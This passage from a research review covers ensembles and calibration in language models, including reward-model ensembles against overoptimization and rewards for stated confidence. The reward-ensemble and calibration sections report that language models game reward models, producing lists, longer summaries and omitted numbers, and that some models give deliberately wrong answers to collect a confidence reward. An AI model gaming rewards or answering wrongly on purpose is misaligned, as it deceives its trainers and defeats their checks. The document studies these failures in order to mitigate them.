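On science and mathematics questions, the ensemble was 41% accurate, with an ECE of 0.40 and a log loss of 4.04. Assigning 25% to each of the four options would give a log loss of 1.39. The training set had 411 questions and each adapter saw them 20 times, so the members had probably all memorized the same answers. Averaging their predictions could not prevent the high log loss, but very strong weight decay on $B_m$ could.

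Some of the improvement in calibration may come from the adapters rather than from averaging. In most of the experiments in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024), one network with a single adapter was better calibrated than an ensemble of 16 separate networks. The paper suggests that having few trainable weights helps, and notes that calibration can worsen if the adapter rank $r$ is too large.

Researchers are now trying to make the adapters differ more. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) gives each of five adapters its own rank, learning rate, bootstrap sample and choice of layers, on models of 7 to 9 billion weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) measures the adapters' disagreement separately at each token, because most tokens in a computer program are brackets, keywords and indentation, on which the adapters trivially agree.

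### Does disagreement vanish in large models?

Five separately pretrained models might also disagree too little. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts from what happens when someone compares whole ensembles with each other. Suppose four networks give "cat" probabilities of 90%, 10%, 80% and 20%. The mutual information among them is 0.280. If the first two form one ensemble and the last two another, both ensembles predict 50%, and the mutual information between them is zero. In general,

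$$\text{disagreement among networks} = \text{disagreement between ensembles} + \text{disagreement within them},$$

with each part measured by mutual information. As the ensembles grow, they all approach the same average prediction, so the disagreement between them disappears. The final prediction is still 50% for "cat", so the total uncertainty is unchanged, but someone who sees only the ensembles' outputs would mistake ignorance for noise.

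Kirsch proposes that a wide network averages many internal predictors in the same way, so several wide networks behave like several ensembles. As he widened small networks trained on MNIST, the mutual information among ten of them, a measure of their disagreement, fell while their accuracy stayed about the same. Yet they became slightly better at recognizing images of clothing as unfamiliar, so their disagreement was still useful for ranking the images even though it was smaller.

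Kirsch then cut ten smaller networks out of a single wide one, and they disagreed with each other almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks did. This fits his explanation but does not prove it, because the procedure explicitly rewarded the smaller networks for being different. He calls the mechanism a hypothesis, and he tested it on small networks and image models, not on language models.

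Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, supply evidence from language models. They compare the members' average log loss $\bar{L}$ and the ensemble's loss $L_{\text{ens}}$ with $E$, the loss of a perfect predictor:

$$\bar{L} - E = \underbrace{(\bar{L} - L_{\text{ens}})}_{\text{removed by averaging}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{ens}} - E)}_{\text{left after averaging}}.$$

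The first part comes from disagreement. The second includes errors that all the members share, which their disagreement cannot reveal.

Disagreement shrank slowly as models grew. According to the fitted curves, a tenfold increase in size lowered it by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. In one family whose members differed only in their random seeds, disagreement fell by 31% while the error left after averaging fell by 42%, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable error. The exact share is uncertain because nobody knows $E$ for real text.

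Uncertainty does not collapse abruptly in these models. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that ensemble members disagree less when they share more of their training before separating, and that this decline follows a predictable curve. Adapters share all of pretraining, so they miss much of the disagreement that independently pretrained models would show.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers also use ensembles while training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to give each answer a score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If it learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

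*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) tested whether five reward models are harder to exploit than one. It compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If five models score a good answer at 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a bad one at 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the bad answer ranks higher by the mean (1.2 against 1.0) but lower by the lowest score (0.5 against 0.9).

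| Rule | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.22 |

One faulty model is enough to make the mean prefer the bad answer, but the two cautious rules reject it.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula for the combined score of $k$ models:

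$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the usual penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. The formula gives the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. In between, it is approximately the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion weights in place of human judges, both to label the training data for much smaller reward models, with 7 million to 1.3 billion weights, and later to score the results. Each ensemble contained five of the smaller models, which started from the same pretrained network but differed in the random initial weights of their last layer and the order of their training data.

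In one test, a language model generated up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble picked the best. With ensembles of 44-million-weight reward models, the judge's final score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The cautious rules led to no overoptimization, but the mean led to some when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited the improvement.

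*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports similar results from one reward model with three output layers, which requires fewer computing resources than three full models.

### Errors that every reward model shares

A more demanding experiment gave less encouraging results. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. For each task, they then fine-tuned each network five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained network.

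All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half of the time. Models that shared pretraining were more likely to overrate the same answers, and this problem persisted at the larger sizes.

In one test, reward models chose among summaries of online posts, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones from the same language model. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members shared pretraining did, and 90% when the members were pretrained separately. The larger model was trained on the same human preferences as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. Ensembles also did better than single reward models when a different language model judged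 the summaries.

Separate pretraining still left the ensembles open to several kinds of exploitation:

- In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half were.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

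Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning moves the answers so far from the training data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

A difference in setup probably explains part of the contrast with Coste and colleagues, whose wrong labels were random and so did not consistently favour any feature of an answer. Human judges have consistent preferences, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn to exaggerate them.

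Later theory supports this distinction. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble of reward models leads to the right behaviour if the models are unbiased, but to whatever their biased average rewards if they share a bias. Shared pretraining can also make disagreement a poor guide to which answers need human labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by how much fine-tuned reward models disagreed worked no better than choosing at random.

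### How well calibrated are language models?

Scoring rules carry over more directly than ensembles because the usual pretraining loss, log loss on the next token, is already a proper scoring rule. A model does best on it by giving each token its true probability. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 versions of publicly available models and found that recalibration lowered their log loss on new text by less than 0.34%, so the models were already close to calibrated on the next token, as far as that correction could detect.

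Later training can make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Wang and colleagues found that the pretrained LLaMA-13B, given only a few worked examples, was well calibrated on common-sense questions but often wrong. Fine-tuning made it more accurate but overconfident in its errors. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier reports that reinforcement learning makes models overconfident, including OpenAI's on GPT-4 (2023).

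Calibration on the next token also does not guarantee a good estimate of whether an answer is right. A model that writes out its reasoning usually reaches an answer in that reasoning before stating it, so it gives the tokens of the final answer probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning is wrong. Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a number, but pretraining does not ensure that this number is accurate. When Damani and colleagues asked the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B for its confidence, its ECE was 0.53 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs.

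### A reward for reporting doubt

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ regardless of the confidence $q$ given with it, so expressing doubt does not increase the reward. Answering "I don't know" gets a reward of 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

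Damani and colleagues subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. A right answer then earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

$$p\left[1 - (1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best report is $q = p$, which gives an expected score of $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected score by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

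The reward for correctness is essential. The table shows the expected rewards when the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| What the model does | Right or wrong only | Brier only | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its best answer, says 60% | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| Gives its best answer, says 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.20 | minus infinity |
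| Gives an answer it knows is wrong, says 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can maximize it by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive with the Brier score but not with the log score.

Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other bounded scores and note that the log score is unbounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition. The reward must be proper, and when the stated confidence $q$ is close to zero, the reward for a right answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. The log score fails this condition because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. But some unbounded rewards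 meet it, such as one that gives $q$ for a right answer and $q + \log(1-q)$ for a wrong one.

They also connect these rewards to a quiz in which a right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model should then answer only if its confidence exceeds $t$. With $t = 0.75$, for example, a wrong answer costs 3. Averaging the quiz over thresholds with weights $2(1-t)$ gives exactly the correctness-plus-Brier reward:

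$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

Tan and colleagues found that models trained on practical datasets did answer some questions wrongly to collect the confidence reward when the reward allowed it. Rewards that met their condition were resistant to this.

### Results on familiar and new questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked some of the relevant paragraphs. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

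| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the right-or-wrong model was right 63% of the time with an ECE of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was lower than before training only because its accuracy had risen. The Brier term nearly eliminated the miscalibration with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets it halved the ECE, but the remaining average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large.

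The choice of reward affected calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Prompting the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyse its doubts lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The Brier-trained model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip that analysis.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (*Rewarding Doubt*, 2025) used the log score without a reward for correctness. They avoided deliberate errors by training only the confidence the model stated after answering. For an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model trained on trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 on new trivia questions and from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. Accuracy on the new trivia questions stayed at 63%.

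On common-sense questions, the ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after), but the chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 54% to 64%.

Further work is extending these rewards, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end. The main results above come from models with 7 or 8 billion weights, far smaller than today's frontier models. Turtel and colleagues improved the calibration of a much larger model in their forecasting experiment, but a forecaster's answer is itself a probability, so that experiment could not show whether a large model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose.
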